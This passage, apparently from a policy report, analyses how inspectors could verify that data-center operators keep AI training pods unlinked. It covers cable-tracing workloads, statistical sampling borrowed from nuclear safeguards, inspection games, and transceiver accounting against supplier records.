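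In a hall with 9,216 cables, an error rate of 1.5% would mean about 138 wrong connections. Most, such as a cable in the wrong port of the right switch, would probably be harmless under a pod rule. But if two pods' switches sit side by side, one misplaced server cable can join the pods. Two fast cables can carry a pod's gradient traffic, so allowing 1.5% of cables to cross the boundary would make the rule almost meaningless.

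A better approach is to let the operator use its discovery tools to find and correct its own wiring errors before it submits the declaration. After that, an undeclared cable inside a pod might require only a correction, while any forbidden cable across a boundary would count as a violation, whatever the reason. The operator's explanation could still affect how the other party responds.

### How long would it take?

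NVIDIA's design for 4,608 B300 chips has 9,216 cables in its scale-out network, half of them between switches. The labor estimate below uses this design as a high case, because an operator following a pod rule would remove many of those cables. The estimate uses the tracing times given above and assumes that inspectors work in pairs, that a pair needs 15 minutes to record a switch and three minutes to read a transceiver, and that each member of a ten-person team works six productive hours a day.

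| Task | Quantity | Inspector-hours | Days for ten inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every switch and its ports | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Read the label and socket at both ends of every cable | 9,216 | 307 | 5 |
| Disconnect every cable briefly | 9,216 | 1,536 | 26 |
| Trace every cable with visible light | 9,216 | 3,072 | 51 |
| Read every transceiver with a portable reader | 11,520 | 1,152 | 19 |

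A team could count all the switches and read all the labels in about six working days, but tracing every cable with light would take ten weeks. Tracing 100 cables this way would take about 33 inspector-hours, or roughly half a day for the team. If the operator removed the spine switches, the remaining 4,608 cables would take half as long to check.

The Slim Fly cluster provides a rough check on these assumptions. Blach and colleagues report that two people removed the old system and wired the new one within three days. Each of the 50 switches has seven links to other switches, which makes 175 cables, and the servers need another 200. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 48 person-hours for 375 cables, or just under eight minutes per cable. The estimate allows ten inspector-minutes for a disconnection test and 20 for tracing with light. Tracing involves less handling than installation, but inspectors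 would work in an unfamiliar building with an escort and have to document every step.

Even small delays per item matter to an operator. Mogul and Wilkes calculate that five extra minutes on each of 10,000 items would add about a week to a deployment. Those minutes total 833 hours of work, so a delay of only a week implies about 20 people working at once. Inspectors in a team that large might get in each other's way, because only a few people can work at a rack at the same time.

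Robots might eventually do some of the counting. Mogul and Wilkes mention them as possible data-center workers, but there is no known published trial of a robot tracing cables for an inspection. Photographing labels and ports in a regular layout looks like the easiest part to automate. Following a cable into a crowded bundle, or unplugging it without disturbing its neighbors, would be much harder.

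### Counting under New START

New START, the most recent treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for checking declared numbers of objects at a secret site. Wasil and colleagues note that it allowed 18 inspections a year and let inspectors confirm the number of warheads on a deployed missile. They suggest that its small number of tightly structured inspections could be a model for data centers.

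At a missile base, the host would first tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors would then choose a missile, and the host would show them its front end with the warheads covered, so that they could count the warheads without learning their design.

A cabling team could do something similar by choosing a whole pod and checking every cable attached to its switch. In a layout of 128-chip pods with one network port per chip, tracing the pod's 128 server cables with light would take about 43 inspector-hours, less than a day for the team of ten. The team would also check the switch's remaining ports and the pod's other networks. Checking a whole pod would give a clear result for that pod, whereas checking the same number of cables scattered across the hall might leave every pod only partly checked.

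The comparison has limits. A missile carries only a handful of warheads, and changing the number takes special equipment and a lot of work, but someone can add a network cable in a few minutes. New START also depended on political consent. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Checking the design during construction

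The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear facilities as well as the material inside them. Under its current rules, a state should provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors then visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings, and return later to look for changes. Early visits matter because concrete and shielding may soon hide pipes that could divert nuclear material. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA laser-scanned the pipework so that inspectors could compare later scans with the originals.

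Bernardi and colleagues explain that data-center crews install patch panels and the large cables between rooms before the server racks arrive. Inspectors who visit at that stage could see the backs of the panels and trace the long fiber runs without interrupting any customer. On later visits, they could concentrate on the short cables and any changes.

The parties would have time to prepare, since Meta begins physical design 12 to 18 months before a site carries production traffic. But construction can be much faster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* reports that xAI's Colossus cluster reached full capacity in four months. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss the whole network installation, so they might have to stay on site while it was under way.

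Early checks cannot help much with halls that already exist, and they become less useful as operators make repairs and upgrades. Mogul and Wilkes quote a colleague who calls large data centers "active construction sites". Inspectors would need a record of each change and would have to trace the affected cables again.

### Managed access and likely refusals

An operator has good reasons to limit what inspectors see. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate safeguards could compromise sensitive information. An inspector with the wrong equipment could copy customers' data from a fiber. The network's layout may also be secret. Bernardi and colleagues describe Amazon's design in detail but, "for confidentiality", withhold the size of its networks and their oversubscription, which an inspector would want to know.

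In arms control, managed access means letting inspectors answer a specific question while the host protects everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. In a data center, the operator could turn off screens, cover the parts of servers that have no network ports and replace customers' names with codes. Its technicians could do the unplugging while the inspectors watched. Both sides could examine the light meters and lasers beforehand to confirm that they can't record data, and any photographs could stay in a room locked by both sides.

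A pod rule also lets the operator keep some of the network design private. Inspectors need to know which ports lead outside a pod, but they do not need full details of how the chips inside it exchange data. The operator could declare each port as "inside" or "outside", and inspectors could trace some of the "inside" cables to confirm that they stay within the pod. Inspectors could not do some of the port arithmetic with only these labels, so they would probably have to trace more cables.

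Operators might still refuse to interrupt a customer's job, reveal serial numbers that identify their suppliers, or open another tenant's rooms. Governments might refuse access to racks used by their armed forces. Some of these objections can be resolved. A test can wait for scheduled maintenance if an inspector stays with the cable, and the operator can hide part of a serial number until inspectors need the rest to resolve a discrepancy. A locked room is a more serious problem if cables from several pods run into it.

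The inspectors must keep the right to choose a cable themselves and see both of its ends. Otherwise, they would check only what the operator wanted to show them. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures. The other party could then respond to the refusal without having to prove that a forbidden link existed.

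## How much of a large hall must be sampled?

Ten inspectors would need about ten weeks to trace every cable in a hall of 4,608 chips. Some sites have many times as many chips, so inspectors there could check only a sample. A sample can still give strong evidence, because inspectors only have to find one forbidden link, not estimate how many exist.

### The chance of finding at least one violation

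Suppose a site has 1,000 pods of 128 chips each, or 128,000 chips, and the operator has secretly linked 10 of the pods. Inspectors draw n different pods at random and check them thoroughly. They miss the violation only if the sample includes none of the linked pods.

If inspectors randomly sample n of 1,000 pods, ten of which are linked, the chance that the first linked pod is outside the sample is (1,000 − n)/1,000. If it is, 999 − n of the other 999 pods are also outside the sample, so the chance for the second is (999 − n)/999. Multiplying all ten fractions, down to (991 − n)/991, gives the chance of missing every linked pod. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without putting anything back.

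Inspectors usually need the calculation in reverse, to find the sample size for a detection probability they have already chosen. Replacing the ten slightly different fractions with ten copies of their middle value makes the equation easy to solve. For N items, d violations and a detection probability of P, the answer is

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives this formula for sampling containers of nuclear material and tells inspectors to round up the result. It also notes that they never need to check more than N − d + 1 items, because a sample that large must include a violation.

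If the operator has linked 10 pods, the two factors in the formula are 995.5 and 0.2589, so inspectors must check 258 pods for a 95% chance of detection. If the operator has linked 100 pods, the factors are 950.5 and 0.0295, and 29 pods are enough. The table adds other cases and shows how long the linked pods would take to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming H100 chips and Meta's speed per chip. At that speed, a single pod would need about 32 years.

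| Linked pods | Time to repeat Llama's training | Pods to check for 95% | Pods to check for 90% | Pods to check for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 years | 777 | 684 | 293 |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 258 | 205 | 67 |
| 32 | 1 year | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| 100 | 4 months | 29 | 22 | 7 |

A target of 95% is strict by nuclear standards. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, lists targets of 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for less dangerous material and 20% for some seal checks.

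A larger site needs a larger sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 32 linked pods, inspectors must check 8 pods out of 100, 88 out of 1,000 or 893 out of 10,000, which is 8% to 9% of the site in each case. The sample has to grow because the same 32 pods make up a smaller share of a larger site. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one because it estimates a percentage instead of searching for a fixed number of people.

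A clean result at 95% means that if the operator had linked 10 pods, an inspection like this one would have found at least one of them 95 times out of 100. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the site complies. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) describes the same limit to inspectors who check shipments for pests: sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than a stated level.

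### Why the pod is a better unit than the cable

The formula needs a value for d, the number of violations, which inspectors can't know. The IAEA instead asks how many items a state would have to divert to make one bomb. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing about 5 kg of uranium-235. A bomb's worth of this kind of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, so the state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Checking five assemblies gives at least a 50% chance of finding a dummy.

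There is no such minimum for cables, because a single forbidden cable breaks the rule. If one of 10,000 cables is forbidden, the chance of finding it equals the share of cables sampled. A 95% chance of detection therefore requires checking 9,500 cables, which is little less work than checking them all.

But one cable joins only two pods, which would take 16 years to repeat Llama's training. A useful training run needs many joined pods, so inspectors who sample pods can plan for a larger d. If the parties want to catch any run that could match Llama's within a year, d is 32 and the sample is 88 pods. They would have to lower d as hardware improves. With chips four times as fast, eight pods could finish the same training in a year, and the sample would rise to 312 pods.

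Pods are also easier to list than cables. To sample cables at random, inspectors need a list of them, and an operator would leave a secret cable off the list. A pod is one or more racks of expensive equipment, and inspectors can count the racks themselves.

Sampling pods rather than individual cables doesn't necessarily reduce the work, however. A ring of 32 pods could need as few as 32 forbidden cables. If inspectors could somehow pick cables at random from a complete list of the site's 128,000 server cables and the 32 forbidden ones, they would have to trace about 11,400 to have a 95% chance of finding a forbidden one. The 88-pod sample contains almost as many cables, 11,264. At 43 inspector-hours per pod, tracing them all with light would take a team of ten about 63 working days.

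### Inspectors who miss what they check

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every violation they check. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it, which can depend on the inspector's judgment.

Suppose inspectors recognize a linked pod 70% of the time. If the operator has linked 10 of the 1,000 pods, inspectors who sample 258 have an 86% chance of finding at least one, down from 95% with perfect recognition. They would need to sample about 370 pods to restore the 95% chance. If the operator has linked only two pods, no sample is large enough to reach 95%, because inspectors would miss both 9% of the time even if they checked all 1,000.

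These figures assume that misses are independent, as when a tired inspector overlooks a cable. But the misses could have a common cause. If there were a 30% chance that the operator had found a disguise that always defeats the inspectors' method, the detection probability for 258 pods would be 70% of 95%, or about 67%. Checking more pods could never raise it above 70%, so exceeding that limit would require a different method.

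Nuclear inspectors combine methods for this reason. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, considered a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 96 rods. A thief could get enough plutonium for a bomb by emptying four assemblies or by taking one rod from each of 384. The inspectors have three instruments:

- a viewer that takes three seconds per assembly but notices only an empty one
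- a digital camera that takes a minute and notices when 30% of the rods are missing
- a scanner that takes seven minutes, including placement, and notices a single missing rod.

A plan with a 90% chance of detecting any of these thefts uses the viewer on 172 assemblies, the camera on 543 and the scanner on 379. The measurements take about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. The scanner accounts for 44 of those hours because inspectors have to allow for a thief who knows what the faster instruments can't detect.

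A cabling team would face a similar choice between quick checks and full traces. Based on time estimates for a walkthrough, reading the labels on a pod's 128 cables and recording its switch takes about five inspector-hours, compared with 43 for tracing every cable. The quick check therefore finds more linked pods per hour if it exposes at least one in nine of those it examines. It would probably do that if the operator were careless, but a careful operator would put false labels on the cables, and the check might then expose none. The sensible plan is to check many pods quickly and trace every cable in a smaller random group.

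The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) recommends much the same approach for finding hidden transmitters. Inspectors could check most pods superficially, open some of the servers and take a few components apart.

The team could do the quick checks first without lowering the probability of detection. Krieger and colleagues had argued that the order of the measurements affected this probability. Joyce and colleagues, including Krieger, simulated thousands of inspections, found no such effect and traced the discrepancy to an error in the earlier formula. Both sides in an AI agreement could run similar simulations before accepting a sampling plan.

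### Grouped violations, closed rooms and early warning

An operator would probably link neighboring pods, since short cables are easier to install and hide. Their location matters a great deal if inspectors save walking time by sampling whole rows, but not if they draw individual pods at random from the whole site.

Suppose the 1,000 pods stand in 50 rows of 20, and inspectors check every pod in 13 random rows, or 260 pods. If the 10 linked pods are in 10 different rows, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. If they are all in the same row, the chance is 26%, which is the chance of drawing that row.

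Stratified sampling avoids this problem. Inspectors divide the site into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The table compares the two plans.

| Plan | Pods checked | 10 linked pods in one row | 10 linked pods in 10 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pod in 13 random rows | 260 | 26% | 97% |
| Five random pods in every row | 250 | 98% | 94% |

Strata can also separate pods that need different checks, such as those with copper backplanes and those with ordinary server cables. An operator gains little by spreading violations across strata. In a seven-stratum example in the IAEA's manual, each stratum's sample is large enough to detect the whole theft if it all took place there. The chance of missing the theft is just under 5% for each of three ways of dividing it among the strata. For plant-health inspections, NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* gives a separate calculation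 for pests that cluster in one part of a shipment.

If 100 of the 1,000 pods are in closed rooms that inspectors can't enter, the sample is evidence only about the other 900. The operator could put all its linked pods in those rooms, and 100 linked pods could repeat Llama's training in about four months. Inspectors could check the cables that come out through the walls, but they would then have to treat everything inside as one pod of 12,800 chips. An agreement that allows closed rooms should limit the number of chips in them, or let the operator delay entry but not refuse it.

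The formula also fails if the operator learns the sample early. Even the quick checks would take ten inspectors about a week for 88 pods. If they drew all 88 on the first morning and handed over the list, the operator would have days to unplug cables at the last pods on it. The inspectors should draw one pod at a time and go straight to it. Both sides need to trust the draw, and rolling dice in front of everyone may be more convincing than running a program on either side's computer. Installing seals or cameras at the pod boundaries before the first draw would discourage changes while the team is working.

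Repeat visits give inspectors more chances to find a violation that stays in place. A sample of 67 pods has a 50% chance of exposing 10 linked pods. Five such visits, each with a new random sample, have a 97% chance. They involve 335 pod checks, more than the 258 in a single large inspection, but each visit is shorter and the first may reveal the violation months earlier. The 97% figure doesn't apply to a violation that exists for only part of the year. A four-month run would overlap with only one or two quarterly visits, so the chance of catching it would be 50% or 75%. Repeat visits also don't help against a disguise that the inspection method can't detect.

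### False alarms from innocent miswiring

The IAEA's formula is for what its manual calls a zero acceptance plan, in which one bad item is enough to fail the inspection. This keeps samples small but is hard on an honest operator of a very large site.

Suppose an honest operator has corrected its wiring so well that only one of its 128,000 server cables joins two pods by mistake. Inspectors who check 258 pods have a 45% chance of checking at least one of those two. With ten such mistakes, or fewer than one cable in 10,000, they would almost certainly find at least one.

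The operator would have to remove any forbidden cable, but the inspectors would still need to determine whether it was an isolated mistake or part of a hidden network. Stewart and Schneider's *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation* describes a similar process for nuclear material. After a statistical discrepancy, investigators examine its causes and look for strong evidence that somebody diverted material or tried to hide a diversion.

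The quickest way to check whether a forbidden cable is a mistake is to follow it. In a ring of pods built for training, every pod has forbidden cables to two neighbors, so an inspector who follows one to the next pod should find another leading onward. If the cable was simply misplaced, the next pod usually has no other forbidden cable. If the pods connect through a hidden switch instead, the cable leads to the switch, which is hard to explain as a mistake. Checking two or three more pods would often be enough to tell, as long as nobody can touch the other pod boundaries in the meantime.

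The inspectors could also check the operator's records. A work order for a repair at that port would support an innocent explanation, and a fast transceiver missing from the inventory would count against it.

If the cause remained unclear, the inspectors could take a second sample. In a two-stage audit standard from ISO (2022), the international standards body, an auditor who is unsure after the first sample draws another and compares the combined number of defects with a limit. Under an AI agreement, a forbidden link would have to be removed even if the total was low, but inspectors could use the second sample to decide how serious the problem was. The parties would need to agree on the limit in advance, or an operator could call every link that inspectors found an honest mistake.

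### The 1963 dispute over inspection numbers

Negotiations over how often inspectors may come can undermine even a sound sampling plan. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors.

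In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the usual American figure was 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet figure was usually three. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the American figure came from the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. By February 1963, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviets were talking of two or three.

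The hypergeometric calculation shows how much these numbers differed. The table assumes 100 unidentified events a year and a random choice among them.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but none of the quotas would have given them close to a 95% chance of detection, and the American case came to depend on deterrence. Burr and Montford report that the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten inspections were enough to deter cheating, and that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

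Whether an inspection quota deters cheating depends on what a cheater stands to gain and lose. If the chance of being caught is 7%, the penalty has to be more than 13 times the gain from cheating undetected before cheating stops being worthwhile. At 3%, it has to be more than 32 times the gain.

The Soviets, by contrast, saw the number of inspections as a measure of how much spying they would have to allow. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator reports that the Soviet official Vasily Kuznetsov rejected any scientific basis for the number. The two sides also disagreed about what the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered in informal talks in 1962, held without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that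 he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his own offer of two or three, and the treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this history as a warning for AI agreements and calls both 1963 numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. That seems right for three and seven. The original 20 had a statistical basis, but choosing a 20% sample was itself a judgment.

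The number of visits would be an even poorer measure for data centers, because a visit can cover any number of pods. If the operator has linked 10 pods, three visits that check 258 pods each would almost certainly expose at least one of them, while seven visits that check 22 pods each would have only a 79% chance. Negotiators who agreed on seven visits and left the details for later could get the weaker inspection. A quota should therefore also state how many pods inspectors may check and how thoroughly.

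### Inspection games

An operator can plan around both random samples and fixed quotas. A branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, models this problem as an inspection game between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. In *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty combine these games with statistics to work out rational strategies for verifying international agreements.

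Game theory adds little to the ordinary formula for choosing sample sizes. The IAEA's manual compares the two approaches for a nuclear fuel plant with seven strata. For the two largest samples, game theory gives 479 and 477 items, and a simplified version of the formula gives 470 and 475.

Game theory is more useful for deciding when to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic game by Melvin Dresher in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party can count the visits. In the simplest case, the inspector has one visit to cover two half-years. The operator gains one point if it cheats without being caught and loses one if an inspector arrives in the same half-year.

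If inspectors always came in the first half, the operator would wait and cheat in the second. If they always came in the second, it would cheat in the first. The best plan is to come in the first half with a probability of one-third and otherwise save the visit for the second:

- If the operator cheats in the first half, it loses a point one time in three and gains a point two times in three, for an average gain of one-third.
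- If it waits, then one time in three the inspectors have already used their visit and it can cheat safely. Otherwise it complies and gains nothing. The average is again one-third.

The operator gains nothing by preferring one half over the other. A heavier penalty helps the inspectors. If the operator lost nine points when caught, the inspectors would use their visit in the first half only one time in 11, and the operator's average gain would fall to one-eleventh of a point.

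The inspectors can do better still by announcing and committing to the probabilities of their visits, but not the dates. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In von Stengel's version, the operator then complies as long as any visits remain. Avenhaus and Okada reach a similar conclusion in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992) for inspections that can produce false alarms, under reasonable assumptions.

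Once inspectors working under an annual quota have used their last visit of the year, the operator knows it is safe until January. A nuclear test ban proposal from April 1963 would have reduced this problem. The United States and Britain offered to replace the annual quota with a single pool of inspections, believed to be 30, to use over seven years, according to a newspaper report from that month (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, Papers Past). The inspectors could then have kept some in reserve until near the end.

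A data-center agreement could go further and leave the number of visits to chance. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of visiting each month, they would average three visits a year, and an operator planning to cheat could not rule out a visit in any month. The operator would have to accept five or six visits in some years.

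## What could comparison with vendor shipment records reveal?

Inspectors can count only the equipment they find, and a cheating operator will try to hide some of it. Comparing their count with suppliers' shipment records can reveal that equipment is missing, even if inspectors never find it. If suppliers shipped 12,000 transceivers to a site and inspectors can account for only 11,000, the operator has to explain where the other 1,000 went.

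### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors have checked stocks against records in this way for decades. They treat each part of a facility as a separate account and draw up a material balance for it over a set period. DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock counted at the end. The part in parentheses is the book inventory, or what should be there according to the records. MUF, the "material unaccounted for", is the book inventory minus the count. A positive MUF means something is missing, while a negative one means the site has more than its records explain.

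DOE distinguishes between items and bulk material. If a facility handles only countable items, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result signals a problem, such as an accounting mistake. A plant that processes bulk material will normally have some MUF because no measurement is exact.

Transceivers can be counted individually, so their balance should come to zero. But a large hall replaces many of them every year, and some pass through warehouses and repair shops. Unless everyone who handles them records serial numbers carefully, the balance will have a margin of error, as it would for a powder or liquid.

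A related check compares the supplier's and the operator's records of a delivery. The European Nuclear Society defines a shipper–receiver difference as the gap between the amount the sender records for a batch and the amount the receiver measures. For example, a supplier might record shipping 500 transceivers while the operator's log shows 480 received. If inspectors took X from the operator's log, the site's balance would come to zero and they would miss the other 20. They should therefore take X from the suppliers' records.

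### How often transceivers fail

An operator could hide a working transceiver by reporting it as broken and thrown away. Inspectors therefore need to know how many failures are believable.

*Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes data that Meta presented at a 2025 conference. Meta's plug-in transceivers averaged 500,000 to 1 million hours between failures, and 550,000 overall. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 1.6% of the modules would fail each year at the overall rate.

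Google's figure is similar. The trade publication Converge Digest reports a talk in which Google's Ryohei Urata said that a cluster with about a million optical links has around 40 link failures a day, which is about 1.5% of links a year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a lower rate from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and leaf switches failed each month.

The table applies these rates to NVIDIA's hall of 4,608 chips, which has 9,216 links and 11,520 transceivers in its scale-out network.

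| Operator | What failed | Annual rate | Expected failures in the hall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | transceivers | 0.9% to 1.8%, or 1.6% overall | 101 to 202, or 183 overall |
| Google | links | 1.5% | 135 |
| Alibaba | links from servers to leaf switches | 0.7% | 63, if all links failed at this rate |

The last two rows count failed links, and a link can fail because of a dirty fiber or a faulty network card. Many faults are also fixed without replacing a part. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that unplugging a network card and plugging it back in fixed the problem 63% of the time for a card Meta designed and 39% of the time for one from an outside vendor. Transceivers may behave differently, but an inspector should not assume that every failed link means a discarded module.

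Meta's figures are the most useful here because they are for modules, but some of the evidence behind them is limited. Converge Digest's report on another talk, by Meta's Drew Alduino, puts the test of plug-in modules at about two million module-hours. At Meta's rates, only two to four modules would have failed in that time.

Failure rates also change. Even after stabilizing, the rate for Meta's network card ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 failures per 1,000 servers per month. Urata said that AI systems often adopt new optical technology too early for anyone to study how it ages for long. For a new type of transceiver, the parties would have to start with a wide range of expected failure rates and narrow it as returns came in.

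### One year in a hall with 11,520 transceivers

The example below starts with the 11,520 installed transceivers and adds an assumed 2% for spares. It uses Meta's overall failure rate, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| | Transceivers | Who can confirm the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock (11,520 installed, 230 spare) | 11,750 | inspectors and operator, by a joint count |
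| Deliveries | + 200 | suppliers |
| Failed modules returned to suppliers | − 150 | suppliers |
| Failed modules thrown away | − 33 | operator only |
| Book inventory | 11,767 | |
| Closing stock | 11,755 | inspectors and operator, by a joint count |
| Unaccounted for | 12 | |

Whether 12 missing transceivers matter depends on how large an honest error could be. Three sources of error are likely to be the biggest:

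- **Counting.** If each count could be wrong by 0.5%, that is 59 modules either way. The errors in the two counts partly cancel, so together they allow for about 83.
- **Timing.** A box of 50 modules could be on a truck or in the operator's central warehouse on the day of the count.
- **Failures.** If nobody outside the company confirms them, any number from 101 to 202 is plausible, which is about 50 either side of the middle.

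If the three errors are independent, their combined error is √(83² + 50² + 50²), or about 109. A gap of 12 is well within that, and an honest operator could have a gap of 100.

Matching serial numbers would be much more precise than comparing totals. The inspectors would know which 12 modules were missing, when each one arrived and where the operator last recorded it. Some would probably be found in the wrong storeroom. But ten inspectors with portable readers would need about 19 days to read all the numbers, and the operator's software list is not reliable by itself. A reasonable compromise is to use the software list and check a random sample of it by hand.

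Repairs can also create false discrepancies between the records and the equipment in the hall. A supplier may replace a failed module free of charge and record this as a warranty claim, not a sale. If inspectors received only sales records, and all 150 returned modules had free replacements, the hall would seem to contain 150 transceivers with no record of shipment. A repaired module may come back with its old serial number, so the records need to show both its return to the supplier and its shipment back.

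### A full spine layer and a chain of pods

Suppose an agreement requires the operator to isolate the hall's pods, so the 4,608 transceivers between the leaf and spine switches have to leave the hall. An operator that planned to rebuild the spine layer might keep them in another building and claim to have sold them. If the supposed buyer had no record of receiving them, the balance would be short by 4,608, about 42 times the error of 109. The gap would be the same size if the operator bought a second set from the usual suppliers and hid it.

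The spine layer also needs 36 switches, and the whole hall has only 100. Switches seldom fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.051% of Alibaba's leaf switches have a critical error or crash each month, which is less than one a year in a hall of this size. The balance for switches should therefore be zero or very close to it, and 36 missing switches would be obvious. Inspectors should probably reconcile the switches first, because there are so few.

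A minimal chain would be much harder to find. To join 128 pods in a line, an operator needs 127 fast connections and no extra switches. Each connection has one twin-port transceiver at each end, for a total of 254 transceivers.

The 36 pods in one hall need only 35 connections, or 70 transceivers. Inspectors would probably notice if 254 transceivers were missing from one hall's account, but that many would connect 128 pods of 128 chips. Those pods contain 16,384 chips, which would fill about three and a half halls of this size.

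| Violation | Transceivers | Compared with an error of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Full spine layer in one hall | 4,608 | 42 times |
| Chain of 128 pods, with every module missing from one hall | 254 | 2.3 times |
| One hall's part of the chain | 70 | 0.6 times |

Inspectors could add up the balances for four halls. If the errors in the halls were independent, the combined error would be about 220, so a gap of 254 would barely exceed it. If the operator exaggerated its failures in all four halls, the combined error would be closer to 280 and could hide the whole chain.

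The operator could connect the pods using 70 of its 230 declared spares. The hall would still contain the right number of transceivers, and their serial numbers would all match the shipment records. To notice the change, inspectors would have to count the spares separately or find the modules in the wrong ports.

An operator could also obtain spare transceivers by falsely reporting failures. If 101 failed in a year and the operator reported 202, it would gain 101 working modules without exceeding the plausible range. That is more than enough for the hall's part of the chain. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the operator to keep every module reported as failed until an inspector or the supplier had tested it. Transceivers don't store customers' data, so the operator would have little reason to insist on destroying them.

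A low-communication training run could avoid the transceiver balance altogether by using ordinary copper network cable.

### Who has the records

Several companies handle a transceiver or switch before it reaches a data center, and each records something different. The table shows the usual commercial practice, which varies by company.

| Who | What they usually record by serial number | What they may not know |
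|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | each chip or server, its first buyer and any warranty claim | the final site, if they sold through a distributor |
| Switch makers | each switch, its buyer and its support contract | where the operator moved it later |
| Transceiver makers | each module, its test results and its buyer | the final user, if another brand resells the module |
| Contract manufacturers | the parts in each product and its factory tests | who bought the finished product |
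| Distributors and resellers | shipments, but often only by part number and quantity | what the buyer did with the goods |
| Customs agencies | nothing; they record the product category, value and country | the specific items and the site |

Switch makers probably have the most useful records, because a support contract often includes the address where a technician should go. Transceiver makers' records are less useful because a module may be rebranded before it reaches the customer.

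If inspectors send a transceiver maker the serial numbers found in a hall and ask whether it made those modules, they may catch counterfeits and relabeled parts, but they will not learn about modules that the maker shipped and the operator hid. To detect those, they need a full list of the maker's shipments to the operator, its subsidiaries and the contractors that build its halls.

Suppliers would object to handing over such a list because it would reveal their customers and sales. A third party that both sides trusted could compare the two lists and report only the differences.

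Large operators often buy for many sites at once and store the parts centrally, so a supplier may know only that 20,000 modules went to a warehouse. The account would then have to cover the whole company, including transfers between its sites. A company-wide total would be a poor check by itself. An operator with 85 halls like the one in the example, or about a million transceivers, could hide 4,250 modules by reporting 50 false failures in each hall. That is almost enough for a full spine layer. The parties would need a separate account for each hall to keep the advantage in the example.

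Customs records are too coarse to check a data hall, but they can reveal large discrepancies between countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion shipper–receiver difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it or show where the servers ended up.

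Investigators can learn more by combining several kinds of records. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced restricted NVIDIA chips through university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. This kind of work is good for finding routes and buyers, but it cannot show that a particular hall has 70 transceivers too many.

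### Transceivers compared with AI chips

Most proposals for tracking AI hardware focus on chips, which are easier to track than transceivers because a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and only a few companies design them. Patel and colleagues use $1,000 as the price of a generic 1.6 Tb/s transceiver. At that price, the modules for a full spine layer would cost about $4.6 million, and the 254 modules for the chain would cost $254,000. One hall's share of the chain would be 70 modules for $70,000, a purchase that would hardly stand out in a reseller's accounts.

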